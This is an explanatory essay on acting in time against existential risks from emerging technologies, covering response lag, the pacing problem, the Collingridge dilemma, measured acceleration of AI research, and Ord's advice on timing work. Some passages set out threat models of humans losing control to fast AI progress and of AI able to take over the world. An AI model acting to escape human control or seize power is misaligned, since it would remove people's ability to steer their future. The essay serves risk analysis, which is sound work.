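# Acting in Time on Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies

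## What it takes to act in time

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear weapons raised the possibility in the twentieth century, and researchers now discuss it for engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. To act in time on such a risk, people must get a countermeasure working while the harm can still be prevented. They have to notice the danger, understand it, agree on what to do and do it. A new technology may develop faster than governments, laboratories and international bodies can take those steps.

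### Existential risks and emerging technologies

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they would affect each person). Existential risks are extreme in both, because they threaten all of humankind with harm from which it would never recover. By this standard, neither a world war fought with conventional weapons nor a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is an existential risk. Bostrom's first man-made example is the test of the first atomic bomb, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

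"Emerging technology" is a looser term. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compares the definitions in twelve earlier studies and draws out five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, a coherent identity that persists over time, a prominent impact, and uncertainty about what that impact will be. The largest effects are still to come. Novelty can also come from putting an old device to a new use, which a regulator watching only for new inventions would miss. Wireless, for example, began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, then connected places such as lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, and only later carried voices.

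*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, uses the historical record to explain why it singles out technology over natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, which is less than 2 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 500 per century. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and President Kennedy put the odds of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His estimate was a guess, and it concerned nuclear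 war rather than extinction, but it is hard to believe that humanity could go through 500 centuries of such crises unharmed.

### Why regulating after the accident fails

Societies commonly tighten the rules on a technology after it has hurt someone, as the United States did with drugs. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), experts widely regarded the 1906 drug law as obsolete by the 1930s, but reform had stalled in Congress. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, whose manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. Congress passed a new law the next year. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* records that the old law had not required toxicity tests before sale, while the new one required proof of safety. Waiting for harm before acting had terrible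 consequences, but it worked because society survived the disaster and could then change the law.

An existential catastrophe either leaves nobody to pass a better law or leaves survivors who cannot repair the loss. Bostrom therefore called the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable". Beckstead and Ord made the same point and argued that the stakes are so large that even a very small chance of disaster can carry an unacceptable expected harm. They expected emerging technologies to be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because small states or even private groups may eventually be able to cause global harm with them. Development might also be fast enough to catch politicians off guard. Since governments cannot rely on trial and error, they have to investigate dangers and prepare responses while both the threat and the remedy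 are still speculative.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by the same two researchers and five colleagues, illustrated the point about speed with the atomic bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima six years after Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt. The brief concluded that a political reaction may come too late if it begins only when a technology is about to be developed.

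This argument applies only to learning from the catastrophe itself. People can still learn from near misses and from smaller accidents with the same technology, if those come first. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argued that the case for precaution rests on the inability to learn from experience, more than on uncertainty as such. Many risks are uncertain, but a society can survive the harm they cause and learn from it. Wiener also warned that careless precaution can misplace priorities, or reduce one catastrophic risk by raising another.

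### Five stages and a subtraction

A response to a new danger has five stages.

- **Detecting:** someone notices a usable sign of the danger. In 2001, to take a case from Beckstead and Ord, Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that seldom kills mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 percent, even among mice with immunity to the original version.
- **Assessing:** experts work out how serious the danger is and what might counter it.
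- **Deciding:** a body with the authority to act commits itself to a measure, as when a legislature passes a law or a company cancels a product.
- **Implementing:** officials write the detailed rules, hire inspectors, build factories or do whatever else the measure requires.
- **Taking effect:** the measure is in place, and the danger begins to fall. A vaccination campaign does little to stop an epidemic until enough people have had the injection.

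Economists who study recessions divide the delay into only two parts, as the textbook section *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* explains. The "inside lag" is the time between a shock and the policy action, roughly the first four stages. The "outside lag" is the time the action then takes to affect the economy. Both lags are long, and their length is hard to predict.

Different obstacles slow different stages. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, found that in the early stages, government departments put daily business first and none takes responsibility for dangers that cut across several of them. They noted that New Zealand's pandemic plans had focused on influenza and that its leaders had not contemplated closing the border, which turned out to be among the most effective measures against Covid-19. The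 political obstacles that Beckstead and Ord listed mostly affect the decision stage. Every country gains from a lower risk, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. It is also hard to reach agreement on speculative measures. Regulation imposes its costs on a few industries and agencies, while its benefits are largely invisible and spread thinly among people, many of whom have not been born.

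The **response lag** is the total time from the first usable sign of a danger until a countermeasure takes effect. The **time margin** is what remains when one subtracts that lag from the time available:

time margin = time available before the harm becomes unpreventable − response lag

If the margin is negative, the response is too late.

Fire engineers do the same subtraction when they design a building. In CFPA Europe's guideline *Fire safety engineering concerning evacuation from buildings* (2023), the time available runs from ignition until smoke, heat or toxic gas would incapacitate people. The time required is the total time it takes to detect the fire, raise the alarm, get people moving and get them to safety. Engineers want the time available to exceed the time required by a comfortable margin, because they may have misjudged either. They can also simulate the spread of smoke and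 watch people in evacuation drills, advantages that a government facing a new technology lacks.

Suppose a harm becomes unpreventable 24 months after the first usable sign. Detection takes 6 months, assessment 6, decision 9, and implementation and taking effect 9 together. The response lag is the sum of these stages, 30 months, so the countermeasure takes effect 6 months too late. Halving the decision stage cuts the lag to 25.5 months, which is still 1.5 months too late. Recalling a dangerous medicine 4.5 months earlier would save lives even after the first deaths, but the same gain makes no difference here because none of the harm can be prevented after month 24.

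If the technology moves twice as fast while the institutions keep their old pace, only 12 months are available. Detection and assessment take all 12, so decision-makers receive the assessment too late to act on it.

| Invented case | Time available (months) | Response lag (months) | Time margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| Decision stage halved | 24 | 25.5 | −1.5 |
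| Decision and detection both halved | 24 | 22.5 | +1.5 |
| Technology twice as fast | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Twice as fast, decision stage halved | 12 | 25.5 | −13.5 |
| Twice as fast, every stage halved | 12 | 15 | −3 |

A **bottleneck** is the stage whose shortening would change the outcome most. At the original pace, deciding is the natural candidate because it is the longest stage, and cutting it from 9 months to 3 would bring the response in exactly on time. But a stage's length matters less than how many months someone could actually remove from it. If the nine months consisted of negotiations that nobody could hurry, another stage would be the better target. At the doubled pace, shortening any one stage would not be enough, because even an instant decision would leave a lag of 21 months when only 12 are available.

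In burning buildings, people are often slowed more by the delay before they start to leave than by the exits. ISO's *Fire-safety engineering* (2009), a technical report from the international standards body, cites studies in which people spent the largest part of their escape time recognising the emergency and getting ready to leave. Training does more to shorten this delay than wider doors, which have little effect, and CFPA Europe recommends it for this purpose.

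Real cases are messier than this example. Stages overlap, such as when officials start preparing a measure before the assessment is complete. If a countermeasure fails, everyone has to return to an earlier stage, and the lag keeps growing until something works. Most importantly, nobody knows in advance that the figure is 24 months.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two older ideas about technology and government bear on this sum, and writers often run them together.

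The **pacing problem** is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Proponents argue that new technologies build on one another and spread quickly, while legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and court cases drag on. Some products then fall under rules written for an earlier technology, and others under no rule. In the invented example, the pacing problem is the drop from 24 months to 12 while the lag stays at 30.

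David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described a different difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young, people could control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The second half of this **Collingridge dilemma** depends on entrenchment, the process by which a society arranges itself around a technology until changing course becomes expensive.

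One of Collingridge's examples, which he called the hedging circle, shows how a technology can become entrenched without anyone intending it. To be safe, energy planners assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true. Expanding the existing system then looks safer than investing in efficiency or smaller, scattered sources, so the planners build more large stations.

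The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma can each occur without the other. If a technology develops slowly and the government can pass any law in a week, there is no pacing problem, but the government may still not know what to forbid until half the economy depends on the technology. If everyone understands a danger from the first day and nobody yet relies on the technology, Collingridge's dilemma doesn't arise, but a legislature that needs three years to act may still be too late. In terms of the stages, the pacing problem is a mismatch between the whole lag and the time available. Collingridge's dilemma affects particular stages, because the first usable sign comes late and implementation becomes slower and more expensive the longer people wait for better knowledge. In the closely related evidence dilemma, acting before there is good evidence may be a mistake, but waiting for it may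 leave too little time.

The remedies differ too. Faster lawmaking would narrow the pacing gap, but it would not help a government that does not yet know what the danger is. Collingridge's main advice, as Genus and Stirling present it, was to choose technologies and policies that people can cheaply reverse, so that societies could correct mistakes soon after finding them, and find them quickly. That meant keeping several technical options open, and preferring small units and low fixed costs to huge installations with long lead times. This advice is sensible for power stations but helps less with an existential risk, where the mistake that matters most is one that nobody could correct afterwards. Even then, a project that people can easily halt is safer than one they cannot.

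### Four views of the problem

People who accept these concepts still disagree about where the main difficulty lies. Some think slow response is itself a bottleneck, so detecting dangers, making decisions and implementing them faster would directly make humanity safer. Others think no institution can complete all five stages once a danger has appeared, so most of the work must be done in advance. Advocates of slowing the technology want to lengthen the time available because they doubt that institutions can shorten the lag enough. Critics of urgency see haste or misdiagnosis as the greater danger, because a hurried measure may miss its target or do serious harm itself.

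## The case that response speed is itself a bottleneck

People who see slow response as a danger in itself think that even competent people who agree with one another lose control of events that move too fast.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), an entry in a research group's online wiki, outlines an argument that doesn't require AI to be hostile. Advanced AI may bring very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. The pace could rise until humans play a negligible part in choosing their future, and a future they have no continuing part in choosing will probably be bad for them. The entry compares this to driving. A car travels some way while the driver reacts and further while it brakes, so even perfect brakes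 can't prevent a crash if the driver has no time to react.

### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagined all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. Astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The United States would launch the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The six years between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to about seven months.

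If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who argued against firing a nuclear torpedo, would have had less than an hour to persuade his captain. Most of this is simply division by ten, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations. He later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

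If technology advanced ten times faster, it would do no harm as long as people also thought, talked and learned ten times faster, because history would take the same course, only sooner. The key step in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people do not. People still need as many hours to read a report or win over an opponent, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by reversing the thought experiment, so that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it quickly, making serious mistakes more likely.

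They argued that faster progress would shorten the time available for each decision while leaving the response lag about the same. They did not argue that it would be worse overall, since it could also bring great benefits.

### Why research might speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought something like this thought experiment was likely to happen, because AI that can do the work of human researchers would greatly increase the world's research effort. They expected this to bring an **intelligence explosion**, a period in which AI doing AI research leads to very fast progress in AI and then in other technology.

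Their estimates date from March 2025. Worldwide human research effort was growing by less than 5 percent a year. More efficient software was cutting the cost of running an AI system of a given ability about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, the two AI trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year once AI could do the work.

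An invented example shows why the change would feel abrupt. Suppose humans supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4 percent a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing 25-fold a year. The total rises from 101 units now to 129 in a year, an increase few people would notice. In two years it is 733, and AI does 85 percent of the work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected research effort to yield discoveries faster in some fields than in others, though. Mathematics and computer science would advance quickly, while slow or expensive experiments would hold back drug development and particle physics. They also expected some of the trends behind their estimate to weaken. The largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply, probably within a decade.

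### How fast AI was improving in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. It gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled human needs for each. A system's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can work alone for two hours. The tasks are better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

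According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon of the leading systems has doubled every 196 days since 2019. It doubled every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024.

Growth in AI time horizons seems to have quickened, but part of the change may come from using human completion time as the scale. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much easier tenfold step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models made the easier step after 2023, which would make the recent trend look steeper than the underlying improvement. The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,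 a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for several such errors, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, though individual horizons were much less certain.

By May 2026 the newest models were almost too capable for the test to measure, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The update came 196 days after the warning, long enough for one doubling even at the slowest of METR's three rates. That gap is a delay in the detecting stage for anyone who relies on such tests to notice danger.

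The new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

A small METR team also spent eleven weeks looking directly for the effect that MacAskill and Moorhouse had predicted, by studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speedup. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending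 on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the earlier pace, measured from March 2024 to October 2025, was already fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative to keep it from competitors, so outsiders have to take some of the findings on trust. Even so, the assessment is the most direct evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

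Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, went further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, the point at which AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, within a year. That extrapolation depends on the doubling repeating, and a single doubling would have very different consequences.

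### What a delay costs

Steady doubling is enough to make delay expensive, even if the doubling time never shortens. If a capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months contains *L/d* doublings, and the capability grows during the lag by a factor of

2^(*L/d*)

Over a lag of 24 months, growth is 4-fold if the doubling time is 12 months, 16-fold if it is 6 and 64-fold if it is 4. Officials who design a rule for the systems they studied at the start will therefore apply it to very different ones. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. Halving the lag reduces the factor to its square root, so with a 4-month doubling time, a government that cut its lag from 24 months to 12 would face 8-fold growth instead of 64-fold.

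If a harm becomes unpreventable once the capability reaches ten times its present level, the time margin for preventing it is about 3.3 times the doubling time *d*, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Doubling time (months) | Growth during a 24-month lag | Time available (months) | Time margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4-fold | 40 | +16 |
| 6 | 16-fold | 20 | −4 |
| 4 | 64-fold | 13 | −11 |

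An institution that responds at the same speed in both cases is comfortably early in the first row and almost a year late in the last. People who hold this view have that kind of failure in mind.

Real forecasts are far less certain than the table. Over 24 months, METR's three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give growth of about 13-fold, 48-fold and nearly 300-fold. All three describe much the same systems and differ mainly in how far back the trend begins, but compounding turns moderate differences in doubling time into huge differences in the forecast. The danger depends on whether systems gain some dangerous ability during the lag, so a 48-fold longer time horizon does not mean 48 times the danger, and nobody knows where on METR's scale such an ability would appear.

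### Steering with old information

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that beyond a certain point, delay can cause sudden failure rather than steadily growing harm. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) is about "time compression", the shrinking of the time that computers and other automated processes need for a task. It borrows from control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats that keep some quantity where people want it. A controller with a delay acts on old data. If it is fast enough, the system is stable. If it cannot keep up with the quantity it is tracking, it tends to "fall off", possibly with catastrophic results, and can suddenly become worse than useless.

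One of his examples is steering a boat. In a version with invented numbers, the boat is 10 degrees off course, and once a minute the helmsman turns it by the full error on the compass.

- **The reading is current.** The boat is back on course after one minute.
- **The reading is one minute old.** The helmsman keeps turning after the boat has come round, so it swings 10 degrees to one side and 10 to the other for as long as the voyage lasts.
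- **The reading is two minutes old.** The swings grow, from 10 degrees to 20 on the other side, then 40, then 70.

With the oldest readings, the boat would have done better with nobody at the helm, since it would have stayed 10 degrees off. The helmsman's skill and intentions are the same throughout, but one extra minute of delay turns a tolerable voyage into a hopeless one. If he corrected only half the error each time, the boat would settle even with two-minute-old readings, but it would take much longer. Someone acting on old information must therefore choose between strong corrections, which can make the error worse, and gentle ones, which are slow, and in an emergency neither may be good enough on its own.

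Sandberg called the difference in speed between a process and the people or devices controlling it a "cybernetic gap". He used "ethical gap" for the difference between the speed of computation and the speed at which humans can work out what they want from it. Nuclear missiles are an example of both. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, roughly long enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. If someone launched one by accident there, the Indian and Pakistani governments would have very little time to establish what had happened, and even less to consider what they ought to do.

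The same comparison of speeds applies to larger organisations. An empire cannot hold a province if rebels can dig in before its troops arrive. More generally, Sandberg argued that an organisation's leaders are unlikely to deal with a challenge that develops faster than they can notice, understand and react to it. Empires coped by giving local governors the power to act at once. Modern states are also layered, from constitutions that change slowly to policies that change often, and this works as long as each layer can oversee the faster one beneath it. Sandberg suggested that a failure of this oversight contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial instruments and their implications.

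An institution might close the gap by changing as fast as the technology, but changing that fast can damage it. Sandberg's idea of a "change budget" is that people, organisations and software can absorb only a certain amount of change and remain recognisably themselves. A transformation they could absorb gradually often damages what made them worth keeping if it happens all at once, and the people who depend on them may reject it. A regulator that rewrote its procedures every few months might keep pace with an industry, but the companies and courts that deal with it could no longer tell what the rules were.

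Sandberg's paper is conceptual and does not measure the point at which a government would fail to keep up. Unlike a helmsman, a government also has many people watching different instruments, and some of them will see the problem early. The analogy is still useful as a warning about how failure might look. Decades of keeping up adequately do not show that an institution would cope, even badly, at twice the pace.

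### Laboratories, computing power and missing ideas

Many of the dangers people worry about involve physical things, and experiments on physical things take time. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built a model of this limit. In Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a simulated researcher chooses one hypothesis after another to test. Intelligence is the probability, β, of picking the best one available instead of choosing at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses would work, the chance of success on the next test is

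β + (1 − β)*r*

If one hypothesis in ten would work, a superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of picking one that works, while an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times. The superintelligent researcher wastes fewer tests but cannot make any single test run faster. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one unit.

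The limit follows from the assumption that a test takes equally long whoever designs it. But a cleverer researcher might find a quicker test, replace it with a simulation, or run a hundred at once. The ninefold ceiling is not a forecast, because Luuk chose the values of β, and it offers limited reassurance. Research that moved nine times as fast would fit a century of progress into about eleven years, almost exactly the thought experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed. Luuk also accepts that purely digital domains largely escape the limit, because trial and error there is so quick. The objection is therefore evidence against a new pathogen or weapon appearing within weeks, but much weaker evidence against such a pace for attacks on computer systems or for AI research itself.

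Toby Ord, whose 2014 chapter with Beckstead compared natural and technological risks, raised a different doubt in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He thought that AI improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. Much depends on how AI research advances. If it is mostly "hill climbing", making small changes and keeping whatever works, current systems may be able to do it, and growth could be explosive. If it needs rare creative ideas, current systems have not yet shown they can produce them.

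Ord expected a further delay after any such breakthrough. He compared a new superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate, who lacks the experience, relationships and trust that senior work requires. Acquiring them might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and is already doubling the pace of science and technology. His median date for it was 2038, though he would not rule out its arrival in nine months.

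METR's assessment of Anthropic came four months after that interview. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards believing that AI would soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to make the next improvement come faster, even with a fixed supply of computing power. The twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of chips for experiments had not yet stopped extra research labour from helping, though it could still do so later. The new evidence therefore weakens Ord's doubt about an explosion less than it weakens any expectation that AI research would continue at its old pace.

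### If change is fast but not explosive

If there is no explosion, the most dramatic version of the argument from speed, in which humans soon play no part in events, fails. The asymmetry remains, because it requires only that a technology speed up more than the people responding to it. In the previous section's invented example, a twofold speed-up was enough to turn a response that was 6 months late into one that was 18 months late. METR found a speed-up of about that size at Anthropic, although its figure describes progress on well-defined tasks at one company, not how fast any particular harm is approaching.

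AI Impacts lists other objections that would apply even to moderate acceleration. One is that deliberate steering may play little part in whether civilisations survive. The missile crisis is some evidence against this, since Kennedy and Arkhipov both had time to choose and their choices seem to have mattered. Another is that the argument would justify worry about almost any fast-moving technology. That seems right as far as it goes, since speed makes a danger harder to deal with, but one needs separate reasons to think the danger exists. AI may also help people detect and respond to risks faster, which would shrink the lag too, though how far governments could use such help is a separate question.

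A full intelligence explosion would weaken the case for making institutions faster. Sandberg, following Bostrom, distinguished three speeds at which AI might overtake human abilities. If the change is slow, society has ample time for considered action. If it is very fast, human decisions come too late to matter, and cutting a government's response time from 30 months to 15 would not help against a change that took a week. At intermediate speeds, there is time to act but little time to deliberate, so saving a few months can decide the outcome. Faster institutions would therefore do the most good in roughly the world Ord expects, where AI advances quickly for a decade or more without a full explosion. His median date would also give governments about twelve years to become faster, far more than they would have if Cotra's naive extrapolation proved right.

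## The case for doing the work in advance

Work finished before the first sign of a danger adds nothing to the response lag. In the invented example at the start, the response came six months too late. If officials had saved seven months by drafting the rules and training the inspectors beforehand, they could have deliberated just as slowly and still finished a month early. On this view, slow deliberation does no harm if it ends before anyone needs the result. Choosing what to prepare is difficult, since nobody knows which danger will come first, or when.

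### When an hour of work is worth most

Toby Ord considered that choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He described one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that favour an early start.

Ord called the reason to wait **nearsightedness**. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to reduce it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk was more serious, that she had chosen the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than research. Nobody could blame her for not knowing, but starting so early made the value of her work depend on luck.

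**Course setting**, the search for a better direction, is worth more when it happens early. A movement that is training specialists for one risk when it needs generalists wastes less effort if it finds out sooner. **Self-improvement** covers lasting gains in ability that take little effort to keep up, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Early gains can be used for more years. **Growth** increases the amount of work people can do later. Money in the stock market might pay for twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour far more. Ord thought an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

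The last factor is **serial depth**, the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are, and some research also has to be done in order. Serial depth sets a minimum response lag that extra money and staff cannot reduce. Ord was least sure of this factor, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

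Ord guessed that research on a specific risk might have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as usual. He therefore advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. Money, influence and supporters keep their value whichever danger turns out to matter. He allowed for some early research on specific risks, but for indirect reasons, such as learning whether a risk is credible or winning the academic respect that attracts more researchers.

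The advice depended on having decades before most of the risk from AI. Ord cited a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate of when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the leading AI researchers surveyed, the median was 2050. By these estimates, 25 to 35 years remained.

An example shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose ten people can each recruit others or work directly on a danger. The group grows by 25 percent a year if everyone recruits, and by 12.5 percent if half of them do. The table gives the person-years of direct work they complete before the danger arrives.

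| Plan | Danger arrives after 25 years | Danger arrives after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Work directly from the start | 250 | 120 |
| Recruit for 20 years, then work directly | 4,337 | 0 |
| Half recruit and half work directly throughout | 720 | 124 |

If the danger is 25 years away, recruiting for the first 20 is about the best plan. But if the danger comes after 12 years, a group following that plan will have about 145 members and will have done no work on it. Splitting the group between recruiting and working on the danger gives up most of what the group could achieve over a long wait, but it ensures that some work is done whenever the danger comes.

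### The advice twelve years on

Ord's central date has hardly moved. His median in 2026 was 2038, though that was for transformative AI, a somewhat different milestone. If that median is right, the timing of his advice looks reasonable, because a decade of building general capacity from 2014 would have ended 14 years before transformative AI. The timing looks much worse if Cotra's naive extrapolation is right, because people would then have turned to specific work only about three years before superintelligence.

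Planning around a median is the weaker part of the essay. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord himself argued that reducing such deep uncertainty to one number leads to bad plans. He was 80 percent confident that transformative AI would arrive between 3 and 100 years from then, and gave it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Ord compares a minister who picks the date that suits him to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it will probably last until events are already unfolding and only hasty reactions are possible.

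Ord instead recommends hedging by putting more effort into the case where AI comes early than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it, while keeping some projects that take years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have a real effect, but a 1 in 5 chance of being too late lowers its expected value by only a fifth. Ord thought governments and academics were doing too little about early arrival, while people already working on AI risk might be neglecting slow projects.

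He also raised a point against his earlier advice. Far fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so an hour of direct work counts for more today. In 2014 he had treated those future researchers as a reason to wait, since they might do the work anyway. Both effects are plausible, and much depends on whether later researchers would build on the early work or would have done it just as well themselves.

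In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, featured the Global Priorities Project essay again. Its curator asked whether the community should have put more into building its funding, influence, general expertise and size. The few people who replied leaned towards yes. One commenter thought that the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that it had several times drained people and money from projects that were producing growth.

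That is thin evidence, and it comes from people who would like their movement to be larger. Ord had better examples. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage lifelong giving, has passed 10,000 members. Ord was unfamiliar with AI governance when the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the idea ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked these successes himself, and AI governance was a bet on one particular risk. People who followed the advice to stay general too closely might have founded the field later.

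### Leaving it to future AI

Ord's list of ways to waste early effort included doing work that later tools would make easier. Some people who expect superintelligence take this point much further. They argue that the only thing worth preparing is **alignment**, which means making the AI pursue the aims people intended. In their view, if the AI is hostile, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it will solve the remaining problems better than anyone could now.

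In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in paying more chemists to search for drugs by hand. They also saw limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expected to come late. But some dangers will arrive before the AI that could deal with them. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. The group would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power.

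Other opportunities close early. The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how large their drone armies become. The last significant international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so the terms of the next one may still be in force during an intelligence explosion. New treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advice would not necessarily speed up the negotiations much. Politicians and chief executives typically stay in office for years, and replacing one can take months or longer. Whoever is in charge when the technology arrives will have to rely partly on what they have already learned.

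MacAskill and Moorhouse's most distinctive argument is about sharing power. Rivals such as the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. As a made-up example, suppose the value of resources to a country is the square root of its share, so that each additional gain matters less. For the weaker side, a guaranteed 20 percent is worth √0.2, or 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth only 0.20. The stronger side gains too, since a guaranteed 80 percent is worth 0.89 and an 80 percent chance of everything is worth 0.80. Both should therefore sign while the outcome is uncertain. Once one side has won, it holds everything, worth 1, and would lose by sharing.

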